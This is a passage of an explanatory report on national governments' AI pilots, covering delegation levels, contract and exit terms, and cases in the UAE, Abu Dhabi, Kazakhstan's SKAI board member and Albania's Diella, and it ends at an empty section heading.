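# Pilot deployments of AI in national governments, their contracts and their revocation

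## What it means to hand government functions to an AI platform

A government function is a task that the state performs under law, such as issuing a permit, paying a pension or listing a case for trial. Officials have used computers for this work for decades, and nearly all governments in rich countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed its members and found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of the 36 countries that answered. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 31 countries use AI for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 in making policy. Public servants mostly use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to draft documents and look things up.

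Some governments want AI to do more than help civil servants. In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15% of the total, as part of an effort to shrink the state using AI. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* puts the planned saving at €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Cuts on that scale only work if software takes over tasks outright, so a government planning them has to decide which tasks to hand over, on what terms, and how it would take them back.

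An AI platform consists of the AI models, software and data connections that a government uses to do its work. A private firm, called the vendor, usually supplies the platform. The vendor may make its own models or assemble models from other firms.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and acts in other computer systems. While a chatbot can explain how to renew a licence, an agent can look up the register, fill in the form and send the letter. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the work of an OECD expert group, which reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a job and work on it for long periods with little supervision. A buyer should ask whether a single agent or agentic AI is on offer, because agentic AI is harder to monitor.

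A pilot is a deployment limited in scope and time, after which someone must decide whether to extend, change or end it. The World Economic Forum (2026) advises governments to test through small pilots before scaling, and to set deliberate limits on what agents may do. Governments tend not to make the final decision about a pilot. The OECD reported in 2025 that government AI projects "often remain in pilot phases", and in its 2026 survey it attributed the accumulation of pilots partly to the difficulty of measuring what they achieve.

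### Buying software and delegating a function

In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed on discounted prices for American public bodies. Agencies pay for what they use and commit to no minimum, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). This is a software purchase, and officials still do the work themselves. Malta also kept its state functions when it bought on a national scale. Residents who complete a literacy course receive a year of ChatGPT Plus, and roughly 574,000 people are eligible, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026).

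A ministry delegates a function when the outcome for a citizen starts to depend on what the platform does with the case. The paperwork may not show when this happens. A ministry that pays per use for a model to help staff with their letters can later connect it to the permit register and let it send the letters itself, without any change to the contract or price list. An auditor checking whether a ministry has delegated a function therefore has to follow a real case from application to decision.

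### Four delegation levels

The delegation level describes how much the ministry hands over. For example, a café owner applies for a permit to put six tables on the pavement. The rules require a clear passage of 1.5 metres, but the owner's drawing shows 1.4.

When a platform only advises, an official handling an application for pavement seating asks it which rules apply. The platform returns the rule and perhaps some earlier cases. The official checks the drawing, decides to refuse and writes the letter. A wrong answer does damage only if the official believes it. Monaco's plan is at this level. *AI assistant planned for every government employee in Monaco by 2027* (Brodie, 2026) reports that public employees should get a dedicated assistant from 2027.

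At the level of preparation, the platform processes the file before an official reads it. It compares the café owner's drawing with the rule, finds the missing ten centimetres and drafts a refusal with reasons, but the refusal has no effect until an official signs it. South Korea's labour ministry uses AI in roughly this way to review the workplace rules that employers must draw up. The World Bank's *AI Use in Public Services*, a collection of country examples, describes a system that flags unlawful provisions and identifies the legal standard they breach, to support the inspectors' own review.

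An AI platform meant only to prepare decisions can end up making them without anyone choosing this. An official who signs 20 drafts a day can read them, but at 400 a day there is little more than a minute for each, and the signature is no longer evidence that a person weighed the case.

With a supervised decision, the platform sends the refusal and it takes effect, though an official can see and override it. If the official is off sick, the refusal of the café owner's permit stands, whereas under preparation the application would be held up. How well the supervision works then depends largely on details such as how many cases each official watches and whether the screen shows the drawing or only the outcome.

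With an unsupervised decision, no official looks at the individual case. Staff see only totals, and the person whose case it is can reach an official only by complaining or appealing. The nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates is piloting something close to this for shipments. According to the World Bank, the system gives each shipment a risk score, automatically clears those within the accepted threshold and passes the high-risk ones to staff. One system can therefore operate at two levels at once, so a ministry that reports a single level for its whole platform has probably left something out.

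### Who controls what

A contract may carry only two signatures, the ministry's and the vendor's. More parties than that have a hand on the café owner's permit.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Ministry | The rules for the permit, the delegation level, and which officials may override |
| State IT agency | The registers, the digital identities and the access rights, so it can cut the platform off from the data |
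| Model maker | How the model behaves, when it changes or retires, and which uses the terms forbid |
| Integrator | The software that joins the model to the ministry's systems, including its instructions and thresholds |
| Cloud host | The machines, the place where the data sits, and whether the service runs today |
| Auditor | The examination of records and samples, and the published findings, but no off switch |
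| Parliament | The money, and the law that permits the delegation or ends it |

One firm may fill several of these roles, or a government may keep some of them separate. Azerbaijan's digital ministry plans to run a shared platform from the firm Wonderful on the state's own "Government Cloud", according to Trend's *Azerbaijan, Wonderful sign MoU to expand AI use in public sector*. The vendor would then not be the host. Estonia plans to strengthen the state's role by issuing digital identities to AI agents so that the government can track their decisions, according to Aldane (2026), in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*.

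Buyers most easily underrate the model maker's position, because the maker's home government also has power over the model. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho trace what happened in 2026 after Anthropic insisted on limits to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On February 27, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On June 12, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted them on June 30. A ministry abroad that relied on either model had no say in the controls, and no clause in its contract could have lifted them.

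### Five questions for any announced case

Announcements about government AI go well beyond what is in operation, and the same wording in a press release can describe a chatbot or a transfer of public power. Five questions distinguish the two.

1. Who makes the final decision? The useful answer is the name or post of someone who could have decided a particular case differently. Titles are no guide, as with Diella, the AI avatar that, Futurism reports, Albania appointed as a minister to oversee public procurement. Nor is the word "autonomous": in Abu Dhabi routine permit cases can run autonomously while officials keep responsibility for final decisions, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative*, and that wording fits more than one delegation level.

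2. Under what legal act? The strongest answer is an enabling act, the law by which a parliament permits a ministry to delegate a function. A regulation or a ministerial order is weaker. A memorandum of understanding usually records only what two parties hope to do, and it gives an official no authority to let a platform refuse anyone a permit.

3. Is the contract public? Without the text, nobody outside can check the price, the vendor's duties or the way out. Competition is a separate matter, though it bears on the same problem. British public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals without any competitive process under the Labour government, by the count in Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), which draws on data from the procurement firm Sell to State. Even if a ministry publishes such a contract in full, the reader has no rival bid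 to hold against it.

4. Who can stop it, and how fast? Parliament may have the power of revocation, the legal act that ends the delegation. The ministry may hold a right of termination for convenience, which lets it end the contract without proving that the vendor is at fault, or a step-in right, which lets it take over the running of the service while the contract is still in force. A stop rule acts sooner than any of these: it is a threshold, set in advance, at which the ministry must suspend the pilot or part of it. All four can exist on paper and still fail because of lock-in, the state of being unable to leave a vendor at acceptable cost or without interrupting services. The remedy is an exit plan, a tested plan for moving data, software and work to another vendor or back to the state. Bilal Bin Saqib, in Geo News' *The state's new operating system* (2026), asks whether a country can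 replace a provider "without rebuilding the state", and that is a fair test of the plan.

5. What has anyone measured? Often very little. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey report any measurement of the impact of AI in government, and 11 carry out audits after deployment. The figures that do circulate tend to be about speed and volume. In a four-week pilot in Utah, 71% of 34 software developers reported saving at least 20 hours; Iceland's government chatbot deals with 90% of citizens' correspondence. Those numbers are worth having, but neither shows how many answers were right. For a permit, the better evidence comes from shadow running, in which the ministry runs the AI beside the existing process and compares the results without giving the AI's output any effect.

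### No country has signed a full-scope contract

As of early December 2026, no country was publicly known to have signed a single contract handing its budget, transport and courts to a software firm. Governments do not publish every contract, so a secret one is possible, but it would be odd for a vendor to keep quiet about such a sale.

Several deals come close to handing government functions to an AI platform in one respect but fall short in others. The widest in scope is Azerbaijan's memorandum with SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. It covers all government institutions, but each project needs a separate agreement, and the next steps are a roadmap and pilots, according to the news agency Report's *Azerbaijan, SpaceXAI sign memorandum on AI cooperation* (2026). Qatar has a five-year agreement under which the American firm Scale AI will explore more than 50 applications, as Digital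 Watch's *Five-year agreement to bring AI-driven improvements to Qatar* reports. Exploring software applications is some way short of running a government function such as the treasury. Among small states, Bermuda has a contract with three firms worth $2.1 million over two years, according to bbc.bm's *Government moves toward AI-powered island*, which is enough to modernise services but hardly enough to run a state.

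The supply of government AI platforms is further along than demand. Abu Dhabi has set up a company to license its government services platform to other states, but Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s AI service Tamm to be made available to international governments* (2026) found no foreign government named as a customer in October. The United Arab Emirates' federal platform has 17 partners, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026), so no single firm runs the whole platform.

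### The example state

Because there is no full-scope contract to examine, the calculations here use invented figures for a hypothetical country. It has 400,000 people and an annual budget of $2 billion. Each year its officials make 600,000 administrative decisions and its courts receive 30,000 filings. It pays a vendor $40 million a year under a five-year contract.

The contract costs $200 million in total. It takes 2% of the budget each year, or $100 per resident. The platform would have to handle 2,400 administrative decisions and 120 court filings each working day, assuming 250 working days a year.

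The delegation level affects staff costs far more than it affects the software. Suppose an official needs five minutes to read one decision the platform has prepared. Reading all 600,000 decisions made in a year takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 people. If the state moves to supervised decisions and officials open only one case in twenty, the reading takes 2,500 hours, or a year's work for one and a half people. But if the platform gets 1% of cases wrong, it makes 6,000 wrong decisions a year, and a random check of one case in twenty will include about 300 of them. The other 5,700 stand unless the people affected notice and complain.

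## National programmes in the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has two separate government AI programmes. The federal government wants AI agents in half of its work by 2028. Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has its own programme, based on agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a local firm called Inception. In Kazakhstan, the government put an AI system on the board of the national wealth fund in autumn 2025, and lawyers have argued since then about whether the law allowed it to do so.

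| Programme | Target | Signed or approved | At work by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE federal government | Agents in 50% of services and operations by 2028 | A Cabinet strategy, a shared platform called FedAI, 17 partner firms | Four agents that help staff |
| Abu Dhabi | An "AI-native" government by the end of 2027 | Agreements with Inception (February 2026) and OpenAI (November 2026) | A food-import pilot and more than 100 other uses of AI |
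| Kazakhstan's wealth fund | AI involved in 70% of management decisions within two years | A government decision to put the system SKAI on the board | SKAI, at board meetings |

### The UAE's federal programme

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, gave the federal government two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI. According to the Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and directors general during those two years on how well and how fast they adopt the technology.

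In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives only the list's four categories: services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. These cover nearly everyone who deals with the state, so an outsider can't tell from them whether pension claims, for example, are in the first phase. At the same meeting the Cabinet launched training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, and told every ministry to form a team under its own minister.

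The UAE launched the first agents two days later. They work on tax audits, procurement, customer service and IT support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes all four as helping employees. The tax agent helps to verify and review data, and the customer service agent finds information for employees answering customers. These agents advise employees or prepare work for them, and a large company might use the same tools.

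Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells AI integration work, describes a workshop in June at which officials gave each federal body 90 days to choose one service, redesign it around agents and launch it. The first launches were therefore due in mid-September. But when the ministerial council for AI met that month, five months into the two-year programme, it heard that the first phase had consisted of training staff, assessing services and choosing priorities. Some of the projects that ministries had proposed would go ahead in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Emirati state news agency, WAM.

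Officials had meanwhile extended the programme from public services to policymaking. In August, more than 100 of them met to start the government's "strategic workstream", which covers drafting policy, forecasting and measuring performance. In September, the prime minister unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor with 32 specialised assistants. They analyse draft laws and policies, compare them with past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Formally, this is the lowest delegation level, since ministers still decide. But a mistake in a recommendation on a law can affect everyone the law covers, and busy ministers have little time to find it.

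On November 25 the Cabinet approved a full strategy, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant that will take requests from the public in ordinary language from March 2027. Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

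### Whether humans lead

Since April, the official wording has shifted towards agents that help officials. The prime minister spoke that month of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and of models that can run a series of actions "without human intervention", though he also said in the same speech that "People come first." By August the guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to Asianet Newsable's *UAE launches agentic AI project to transform 50% of govt operations*, which carries the state agency's text. In November the target was a move to "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The National translated the strategy's subject as "assistive AI", though a translator's choice is weak evidence.

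The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a ministry need not allow a model to do everything it can do without a person. But neither the April speech nor the August principle is specific enough to settle an individual case. "Human leads" could mean that an official signs every refusal, or that an official wrote the instructions last year and has not opened a file since.

A list giving each task's delegation level would show which tasks need a signature. Officials discussed frameworks for classifying tasks at the August workshop, so such a list may exist in some form. If the government published it, an auditor could check whether the tasks that need signatures have them.

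As for who could stop an agent, Faisal mentions an Agent Control Tower, which AI systems and human reviewers will audit continuously. The public accounts of the programme contain no rule for stopping an agent, and the April incentive discourages ministers from suspending even a faulty one, because doing so slows adoption by the government's own measure.

Judging by the announcements, the programme's legal basis is a series of Cabinet decisions. None of the announcements mentions an enabling act or a vote in the Federal National Council, the country's consultative assembly.

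### Counting to 50%

The government has announced no formula for the 50%, and what it covers keeps changing. In April it covered sectors, services and operations. The Cabinet dropped sectors in May, and the list became operations, services and tasks in August, then operations, services and procedures in November. Each ministry's team also sets its own targets and indicators, so two ministries could both report 50% and mean quite different things.

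In the example state, what 50% means depends on whether the state counts services or decisions. Suppose its 600,000 decisions a year come from 100 services, with the ten largest making 54,000 each and the other 90 sharing the remaining 60,000 equally. The state could reach 50% of services by putting agents into 50 of the smaller ones, which make under 6% of decisions. It could pass 50% of decisions by putting agents into six of the large services and leaving the other 94 unchanged.

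If the UAE measured its 50% target by number of services, it could start from the 1,633 digital services its federal bodies offered over the past year, half of which is about 817. The count would also depend on what AI has to do within a service for that service to qualify. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables, especially simple ones with many cases. He thought fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would be much harder, because of trust and accountability.

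Under the loose reading, Mira alone might be enough to reach 50%. The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, and Faisal reports that every government service should be on it before the end of 2027. If a service counts as "supported by Agentic AI" once a resident can request it through an assistant, the government could pass 50% without changing how any official handles a case. It is not known whether the government intends to count services that way. An auditor should ask before the deadline, because ministers will have a strong interest in how services are counted once it has passed.

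Other targets in the strategy have similar problems. One is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. An office that already gets 95 decisions in 100 right can't get 90% more right, but it could cut its mistakes by 90%, from five in 100 to one in 200. Showing this requires knowing the error rate before the agents start, which the announcement doesn't give. The target of halving the time government operations take also needs a starting figure, though most ministries can probably get one from their own case records.

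### The firms behind the federal programme

Two days after the Cabinet meeting, the government presented the first 17 firms that will supply FedAI, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). On the same day it announced partnerships with nine companies to train federal staff: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture (WAM, *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships*, 2026). Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud are on both lists, so they will train some of the officials who later judge their products.

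The announcements contain no prices, contract lengths or exit conditions. The government wants at least 90% of its agent systems to run inside secure government infrastructure. The Cabinet has also added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies. If the UAE releases that section, it would probably be more useful than the strategy to officials drafting contracts in other countries.

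### Abu Dhabi's agreements

Abu Dhabi's programme is further along than the federal one and has a more detailed public record. The Department of Government Enablement, which has about 1,200 staff, runs the Abu Dhabi programme.

In February 2026 the department signed an agreement with Inception, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI group G42, to use AI in two back-office functions. In procurement, the software will register suppliers automatically, place repeat orders, help draft tenders and assist with negotiations. In personnel, it will match Emirati jobseekers to posts on the government's talent platform. The Department of Government Enablement (2026) expected about 25 uses of AI in procurement and at least 10 in personnel, out of a list of more than 200 across the government. It reported that more than 100 uses on the list were already running in February, although a "use" can be anything from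 a translation tool to an agent that places orders.

The personnel system continually adjusts its matching using data on who was hired and who stayed, so the system an auditor tests in January is different from the one that ranks candidates in June. If managers have tended to pass over a certain kind of applicant, the data will reflect that, and the matching may come to do the same. A ministry that buys such a system needs to retest it on a schedule.

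The agreements with OpenAI followed on November 2. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists four. Only one, an initiative called Machine-Readable Government, is directly about running the government. Two others bring OpenAI's models to the state oil company ADNOC and the sovereign investor Mubadala. In the fourth, OpenAI and Inception42, also a G42 company, agreed to promote and sell AI to government, business and education in the UAE for five years. This is the only contract length anyone has announced, but the agreement is between two suppliers, so it does not show how long the government has committed itself to either.

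The buyer and sellers have close ties. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser, and that MGX, a fund G42 backs, has invested in OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the UAE government, tuned to the local dialect, political outlook and limits on speech. Whether the permit system uses that version is not public. If it does, tests of the ordinary ChatGPT would not settle how the permit system behaves, and an auditor would have to test the tuned model.

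### How a food-import rule becomes software

Machine-Readable Government has one working pilot, which checks food import applications at the emirate's Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. The authority's rules fill thousands of documents. Officials used to compare each application and its supporting papers with those rules by hand.

As an invented example, suppose a rule requires cheese to arrive in Abu Dhabi with at least half of its shelf life left.

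Before anyone applies, the Policy Adoption Engine, software from Inception42, converts the written policy into automated checks. For the cheese rule, a check needs the product type and the production, arrival and expiry dates. It divides the days left at arrival by the total shelf life, and the cheese passes if the result is at least 0.5. The check also keeps a link to the clause it came from.

When an importer applies, the system has to find the facts in the application, pick out the rules that cover cheese, and run the checks. If the cheese has a shelf life of 180 days and 84 are left, the fraction left is 0.47, so the shipment fails and the system attaches the clause to that finding.

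Finally, the file goes to an official, who sees the finding and the rule it is based on, then decides. Faisal Al Hawi, who directs the department's AI Factory, told The National that AI does the laborious work while people keep responsibility for judgement and decisions. By his account, the pilot uses AI to prepare decisions.

The link to the clause is an improvement on many AI systems, which don't show the official where an answer came from, but it helps catch only some errors. Suppose the ship docked a week before the inspection. On the day it docked, 91 days were left, which gives 0.51, and the cheese would have passed. The result therefore depends on whether "arrive" means the docking or the inspection. An experienced officer knows how the authority reads the word, but whoever converts the rule has to choose a meaning, and that choice applies to every shipment. The audit trail will show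 the right clause whichever meaning they choose. A ministry copying the method should therefore have its lawyers sign off each converted rule, much as they would a new regulation, and publish the converted version next to the original.

The department's public descriptions also don't specify whether AI converts each rule once, for ordinary software to apply, or a language model reads the rule again for each application. Ordinary software would give the same answer every time, but a language model could give different answers for two identical shipments. The first design is much easier to audit, so a buyer should find out which one is on offer.

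It's also unclear how much the system will do without an official. Gulf News reports that it is not meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This is a sensible limit that few other programmes have announced. Yet the next applications on the department's list include construction permits, business and freelance licences, and procurement. Freelancers can't legally work without a licence, so refusing one seems to materially affect their rights. Either an official will always decide on those licences, or the department interprets "materially" more narrowly than a freelancer would.

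### From days to minutes

The pilot is best known for its speed. Al Hawi, who works for the department that runs the project, told The National that some complex cases now take minutes instead of a few days to a week. The interview mentions no outside measurement and gives no number of cases, average or error rate.

The claim is plausible for the check itself, since language models can quickly compare an application with a large body of written rules. But the importer cares about the time from application to answer. If the system finishes in five minutes and the file then waits two days for an official, the importer has waited two days. If the answer does arrive within minutes, the official can't have spent long on the file. Officials could still exercise judgement at that speed if enough of them are on duty and most files are simple. The department could show this by publishing both the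 median time to a final answer and the median time an official has the file open.

Accuracy needs a separate test. The authority could give officers a few hundred finished cases they have not seen, with the system's findings removed, and count how often they reach a different result. Nobody has published such a comparison. It would be more credible if a body outside the department, G42 and OpenAI ran it, because the three have close ties.

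Other governments may also wonder whether they could move as fast. The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI* argues that the emirate's model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in ways a democracy can't. That seems right for merging departments' data and procedures at short notice, but less convincing for the food-import pilot. The pilot applies existing rules and changes no legislation, so a parliamentary democracy could run the same experiment in one agency next year.

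### Abu Dhabi's public contract terms

The contract for Machine-Readable Government is not public, but Gulf News and The National have reported what officials say are several of its terms.

| Term | What Abu Dhabi has announced |
|---|---|
| Data | The government owns all data the system generates |
| Training | OpenAI may not train models on that data |
| Location | The models run on machines in UAE data centres |
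| Software | The department owns what it builds on top of OpenAI's models |
| Law | Abu Dhabi law and UAE cybersecurity standards apply |
| Failure | The system is "fail-closed": it blocks access when a security check fails |
| Price and length | Nothing |
| Errors and liability | Nothing |
| Changes to the model | Nothing |
| Termination and exit | Nothing |

Nearly all the announced terms concern data and ownership. Ownership of the converted rules in particular should reduce lock-in, because the department could take them to another vendor's model. The rows with no announced terms cover what an auditor would need to know after something went wrong, such as who pays the importers if a faulty check turns away 200 good shipments, or how much notice the food authority gets if OpenAI retires the model. The Dh13 billion ($3.5 billion) cited in coverage of the project is the budget for the emirate's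 whole digital strategy from 2025 to 2027, so it doesn't show what OpenAI earns.

### SKAI, the AI on Kazakhstan's wealth fund board

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which holds the state's stakes in large companies such as the oil producer KazMunayGas. In October 2025 the fund presented SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, as an independent member of its board of directors "with voting rights". SKAI analyses board decisions going back to 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025).

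SKAI has no foreign vendor. It runs on a Kazakh language model owned by the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and has no connection to the open internet, so the fund avoids the risk that another country's government cuts off the model. But SKAI is hard to call independent, because the fund supplied its data, the ministry owns its model, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs the board it sits on.

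At its first meeting, later that month, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The percentage matches those sums, but *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) also gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers the year before. The earlier contract count is probably a mistake, either by SKAI or by whoever wrote up the meeting. It is unlikely that 516 producers shared 414 contracts, and even less likely that the number of contracts grew seventeenfold while the number of producers fell. SKAI cannot be asked about a mistake later, as a human director could, so the board needs a named official to check its figures before it reports them.

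By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings. The fund's managing director for digitalisation said at a government briefing that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI writes an opinion on each one and then votes. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that SKAI voted in favour of practically every item, as did the other members. That makes 18 to 42 votes, and there is no public sign that any of them changed a result. If the human members were all in favour anyway, the decisions would have been the same without SKAI.

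### Whether SKAI's vote is lawful

Under Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can be a member of a board of directors. Samruk-Kazyna responds that a special law governs the fund, and that under this law the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. That shareholder is the Government, which elected SKAI.

In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis from the law firm Unicase, Ospanov (2025) finds this argument weak. The special law specifies who elects the directors but not who may be one, and Kazakhstan's general company law applies where the special law has no rule. If election by the shareholder were enough, Ospanov notes, the Government could perhaps also elect a company as a director, which the general law doesn't allow.

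Kazakhstan's financial regulator took the same position in January 2026, replying to an association of minority shareholders that had asked for a ruling. The regulator wrote that only a natural person can sit on a board, and that this rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports the reply, which the association published, and also that the association had asked the Prosecutor General to assess the appointment.

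Comparing the board's total membership with its number of human members can show whether SKAI then left. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) gives the total in the notices it publishes when the board's membership changes. It published *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) before SKAI was included in the count, and *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) in December. After the regulator's reply, it published *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) in April and *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) in May. The number of human members follows from the changes in these notices and from the names and joining dates in the fund's own list, Samruk-Kazyna's *board of directors*.

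| Notice | Change | Human members | Exchange's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | One member leaves | 6 | 6 |
| December 2025 | Yerbolat Dossayev joins | 7 | 8 |
| April 2026 | Dossayev leaves | 6 | 7 |
| May 2026 | Nurlan Baibazarov joins | 7 | 8 |

From December on, the exchange's total is always one higher than the number of humans. The extra member is almost certainly SKAI, which the fund includes in its own list. In April, the state news agency Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* gave a different total, listing six board members by name without SKAI. The exchange's notices use the wording "eight people", which counts SKAI as a person, although in the regulator's view SKAI cannot be a director because it is not a person.

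The extra seat could determine whether a board meeting is valid. If the quorum is half of the members, three people and SKAI make a quorum on a board of eight. If SKAI doesn't count, the board has seven members and needs four people, so the same meeting is invalid. Ospanov raises a related problem with votes by post, because somebody has to sign SKAI's ballot and the company law forbids directors to delegate their functions. This board approves large borrowings and the purchase of stakes in other companies, so an investor on the other side of such a deal has reason to worry. Ospanov advises investors to obtain a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

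But few people could bring such a case. Under the company law, a director who voted against a board decision or missed the meeting can challenge it, as can a shareholder whose interests it harms. The fund's only shareholder is the Government, which appointed SKAI, and the directors have nearly always agreed. An appointment can therefore conflict with the law for a long time before a court considers it. A parliament that wants to prevent this could give an auditor or an ombudsman the right to sue.

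The fund could have had the analysis without the legal trouble by using AI as a non-voting observer. International Holding Company, a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, added such an observer to its board in 2024. The system, Aiden Insight, follows the discussion and offers data and recommendations but has no vote.

The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, told a government meeting that within two years the group would take 70% of management decisions with AI's participation, according to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. "Participation", like the UAE's "supported by", is a loose term that could cover a manager who asks a chatbot for a summary before signing. Zhakupov also expected the group's 62 AI projects to bring in more than $1.3 billion over five years, but this forecast comes from the people running the projects.

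*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the fund got a new head on December 1, 2026. According to Kazpravda.kz's *Фонд «Самрук-Қазына» и его компании должны стать «пионерами» внедрения передовых технологий*, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave the Government a month to draw up a reform of the fund and said that AI must not turn into a toy. Tokayev was speaking of AI in general, and SKAI's future is open. The Government could easily take SKAI off the board, since as sole shareholder it removed Dossayev in March with a single decision. The fund could still use SKAI's analysis afterward.

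## Small-state cases in Albania, El Salvador and Bermuda

Albania has an AI "minister" called Diella, El Salvador has a seven-year agreement with Google, and Bermuda is paying three firms to help make it an "AI-powered island". Albania's case is the most famous and has already been through the country's Constitutional Court. There is no public record of Diella deciding a tender, and in July 2026 the government was still preparing the system meant to handle them.

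### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's online services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement. Tenders were to move to it step by step, and Rama promised that they would become "100% free of corruption". The government gave no details about human oversight or protection against manipulation, as The Express Tribune (2025) noted at the time.

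The chatbot still performs its original function, which version 4.0 improves. Residents describe what they need in ordinary language, and the software finds the right service, opens it and helps them through the steps until the document is ready. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports figures from a video message by the avatar, none of them about tenders: more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 officially sealed documents since launch, and about 20,000 interactions a day on the new version.

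### Whether Diella has decided a tender

It almost certainly hasn't, judging by the government's own timetable.

| Date | What the government announced |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Diella will be in charge of public tenders |
| March 2026 | The AI reform of procurement should be complete in 2027 |
| May 2026 | The specifications are ready, and building can begin |
| July 2026 | A first test should follow in 2027, with possible use from 2028 |

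The March target comes from NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), and the July dates from Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). The May entry comes from the Albanian Government's transcript of a press conference that Rama gave with the head of the Public Procurement Agency. In it, Rama objects to the impression that Diella "simply rests". Local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, and the World Bank had just cleared them without objections. But someone still has to build the system, and the clearance can't show how well it will work.

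The government promotes Diella heavily and would have good reason to publicise its first contract award, so officials seem unlikely to have used the chatbot informally in a tender without announcing it.

The AI that evaluates bids may not be Diella. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, understood that AKSHI would buy a different system for this. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama has also announced a second AI, Gjoni, which will concentrate on certain procurement processes. The name "Diella" could therefore come to mean a chatbot, a tender system or a brand for both. An auditor should ask for a list of the separate systems and their versions, because a good record at issuing certificates is not evidence that a system can compare bids well.

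### Who would make the final decision

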